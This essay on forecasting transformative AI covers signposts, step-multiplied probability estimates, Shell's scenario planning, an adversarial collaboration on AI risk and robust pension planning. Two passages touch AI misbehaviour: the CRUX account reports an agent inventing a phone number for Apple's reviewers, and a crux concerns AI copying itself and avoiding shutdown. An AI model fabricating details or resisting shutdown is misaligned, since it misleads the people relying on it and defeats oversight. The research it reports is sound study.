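*AI 2027* has three authors, who thought an ordinary 2029 was only slightly more likely than not. Their median dates for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They accepted that their view would have proved wrong if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

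So the two sides may agree about 2029 and still differ by decades about the 35-year-old's retirement. Suppose early 2029 would look ordinary 85% of the time if transformation is coming by 2060, and 99% of the time if it isn't. If it does look ordinary, a 30% credence in transformation by 2060 should fall to about 27%, which probably won't discredit either side.

A signpost also needs a rule for deciding whether it has happened. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post by a sceptic of fast timelines, predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of that year. Readers could disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face was scary enough to have already proved this wrong. The same post's prediction that AI will not have fully automated AI research is easier to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the company's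 loose forecast of fast progress specific enough to be proved wrong. It gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, and calls it unfortunate that Anthropic made no predictions about the steps on the way.

Different signposts can also give conflicting results. Overall, measured progress has been about two-thirds as fast as in *AI 2027*, but a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts puts AI companies' revenue at 80% of the predicted level and uplift (how much AI speeds up AI development) at only 17%. Anyone who picks a measure after seeing these figures can find support for either view.

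METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what length would correspond to a machine that can replace programmers, or whether any finite length would. People also disagree about how the trend in task length will change, so they can forecast very different dates from the same measurement.

A better signpost might be a task from ordinary working life. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes CRUX, a project that runs such tests to update people's expectations of AI. In the first test, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of some credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was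 spent on developing the app, and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Few people would have guessed those details from a test score. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and none of them co-wrote *AI 2027*. Such a test could serve as a signpost only if both sides wrote down their expectations before the agent started.

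Even then, people may not change their minds as much as they said they would. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities required, and hedgehogs by 19%, according to Collins. If AI becomes reliable at booking travel and the 35-year-old's credence should rise from 30% to 43%, a typical fox would stop near 38% and a typical hedgehog near 32%. People who write the numbers down can at least see how far short they fell.

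### Ten steps to 2043

Another method is to break a forecast into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay competition whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. Each percentage in the middle column assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column gives running totals calculated from their estimates.

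| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
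| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Readers can see which steps they disagree with. Someone who thinks that wars, regulation and the other possible derailments pose no threat still gets only 1.1%. Raising only the estimate for running costs, from 16% to 60%, gives 1.5%. Sanders worked at OpenAI and both men expected stunning progress, so a low estimate on this question doesn't imply a low opinion of AI.

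Critics of the method object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the final estimate too low. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%, and ten with a 90% chance each give 35%, so slightly underestimating every step can make the final estimate much too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they name two mistakes that would make such a framework unfair and say they avoided both.

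One mistake is to overlook other routes. For example, AGI might learn a trade no faster than a person, but a company could then copy the trained system a million times. If copying would be good enough, the second step is not strictly necessary and its 40% is too low.

The other is to estimate each step as though the earlier ones hadn't happened. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance, because progress in AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Multiplying 50% five times gives 3%. The correct answer is far higher:

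0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

After one step succeeds, the next already has an 82% chance of succeeding, because the first success is evidence that progress is easy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust their estimates in this way, for instance by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster. But it is hard to imagine eight successes in a row vividly enough to estimate the ninth step's chance properly.

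Breaking a forecast into steps guards against the error in Bar-Hillel's marble experiment, where people overestimated the chance that a series of likely events would all happen. It can also introduce the opposite error, making an outcome seem less likely than it is. One check is to break up the forecast of continuity too. An ordinary 2060 depends on many things going a certain way, and if six independent upheavals each have a 90% chance of not happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 53%.

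In the 1990s, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested the method by having people estimate quantities with known answers. It helped most when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it, but it could make other estimates worse. The forecast for 2043 can't be checked against an answer for some time. It also doesn't cover the last 17 years of the 35-year-old's mortgage, when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI was much more likely.

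### Shell's scenarios

Scenario planners write several stories about the future and ask what an organisation would do in each. Pierre Wack, who ran this work at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1985) that ordinary forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right, so managers come to rely on them. Most assume that tomorrow will be much like today, and they fail when the world changes. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% the next year, but it shrank by 1.8%.

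Wack's first scenarios did not help much. Two obvious uncertainties for Shell's French company were whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Combining them produced four scenarios, each with a simple strategy that conflicted with the others. A later set of four global scenarios had the same problem. Managers who routinely risked millions of dollars on drilling could see that the future was uncertain, but had no basis for deciding what to do.

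The planners then separated what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose consequences hadn't yet arrived. Wack's example is a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and in cities downriver some days later. In the oil business, Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, giving it good reason to stop expanding production and raise prices instead. A price rise that had looked like one possibility among several now looked close to inevitable. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell's managers were ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

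The 35-year-old can make the same distinction. Nearly everyone who will be over 34 in 2060 has already been born, so without a catastrophe there will be many old people under either view. It is uncertain whether anyone will need to pay them a pension.

Wack also included one "surprise-free" scenario in every set. In his experience it rarely came true, but managers recognised their own outlook in it, and without it they would have found the other scenarios threatening and rejected them all. Similarly, someone who expects an ordinary 2060 may be more willing to think about a transformed one if the forecast includes both.

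It is hard to say how well scenario planning works. Shell is only one company, and the man in charge of its scenarios wrote the best-known account of them. The business magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios have trouble using them to make decisions. According to a later article in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. If so, Shell's success in 1973 is not the right test of them, and supporters need to propose another.

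### When stories inflate the odds

Tetlock tested the claim that scenarios make people less overconfident. An industry of consultants had encouraged businesspeople to imagine a wider range of futures and build a full story around each (Econlib, 2006). Tetlock had experts do this for Japan and for Canada, including Quebec's possible independence.

The stories made many of the futures seem more likely, so experts gave competing outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, lost the most accuracy because they found it easier to imagine how each story might come true.

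This fits the earlier experiments in which imagining an outcome made it seem more likely. Any future with a better story still has an advantage even when the probabilities are made to add up to 100%. It is therefore safer to set the probabilities first, then write the stories to find out what each future would require, and change a probability only when a story reveals a new fact or cause.

Training can reduce the problem. In a later tournament on world politics, Tetlock and his colleagues taught some forecasters to imagine more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These forecasters did somewhat better than untrained ones. The questions looked only months ahead, so the result may not apply to forecasts over decades.

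### Eight weeks of argument

Researchers can bring together people who hold different views instead of asking one person to combine them. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters ended its 2022 tournament with very different views on AI. It published the results in March 2024.

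*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays and other material on the danger. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes", signposts that would change people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

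Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions drawn from these and careful forecasts on four.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even these small changes were partly due to outside events. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six gave growing attention from governments and the public as their reason.

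One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes, even though people often argue about them.

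The sceptics also expected major change. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, compared with 88% in the worried group. The two groups also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the worried group. But they differed by about four centuries on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

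Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Eight weeks of evidence about AI could not easily change either preference.

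Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly for the AI project, so people with milder views might have changed their minds more. By the end, participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding, a popular explanation for the gap, can't account for most of it.

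### Choosing a pension without settling the argument

If 80 hours of discussion won't settle the question, the 35-year-old needs a plan that works without an answer. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. They start with a plan, use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and find the best plan for it, whereas Lempert's team wants a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it is the best in none.

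A table can show a simple example. Suppose the 35-year-old can save £500 a month. Under "save as usual", it all goes into a pension that can't normally be accessed before age 57. Under "keep options open", £350 goes into the pension and £150 into savings available at any time, for retraining or a few years without work. The scores are illustrative and represent how well life would go, with 100 as the best. Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available in the same future.

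| Plan | Continuity | Transformation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save as usual | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Save nothing | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Keep options open | 95 | 55 | 5 |

With a credence of 30% in transformation, saving as usual has an average score of 82, saving nothing 32 and keeping options open 83. If p is the credence, saving as usual and keeping options open are equally good when:

100 − 60p = 95 − 40p

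This gives p = 25%. Saving as usual is best below 25%, keeping options open is best from there to about 94%, and saving nothing is best above that. Someone who can't settle on a probability could choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, which is to keep options open.

The thresholds are only as reliable as the scores used to calculate them. For example, if an employer contributes to a pension only when the worker does, keeping options open costs more in an ordinary future. If that reduces its score under continuity from 95 to 90, the lower threshold rises from 25% to 40%, and the 35-year-old should save as usual.

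Looking for failures, as Lempert's method requires, exposes a bigger weakness in the table. It treats transformation as a single future, but machines might take away people's wages while leaving most prices as they are. Suppose that in that future saving as usual scores 50, saving nothing 10 and keeping options open 60. If more than about one in eleven transformed futures are like this, saving nothing is never the best plan, even for someone certain that a transformation is coming. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention people who expect AGI so soon that they neglect saving and having children. On these scores, to justify not saving, they would need to be confident about the kind of transformation as well as its timing.

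The table also shows which signposts are worth watching because they would change the plan. If AI still can't reliably book travel by the end of 2029, the credence in the earlier example falls to 18%, and the 35-year-old should go back to saving as usual. A productivity boom would raise it to 81%, a far larger change, but the plan would stay the same.

Governments can look for robust plans in a similar way. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report from a European think tank, proposes twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios for AI, and warns against betting heavily on any one scenario. The joint statement in Asterisk, written by people who disagree about the long run, supports independent audits of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. A policy that suits every scenario may still be too weak for the worst one, and planners can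 test it only against the scenarios they have thought of.

Water authorities in the western United States have used robust decision making to prepare for droughts of unknown severity. It is hard to establish whether the method leads to better results than ordinary planning, because nobody can observe the same river under both plans. The 35-year-old may improve the decision more by finding out what the employer contributes than by spending another month refining the 30%.
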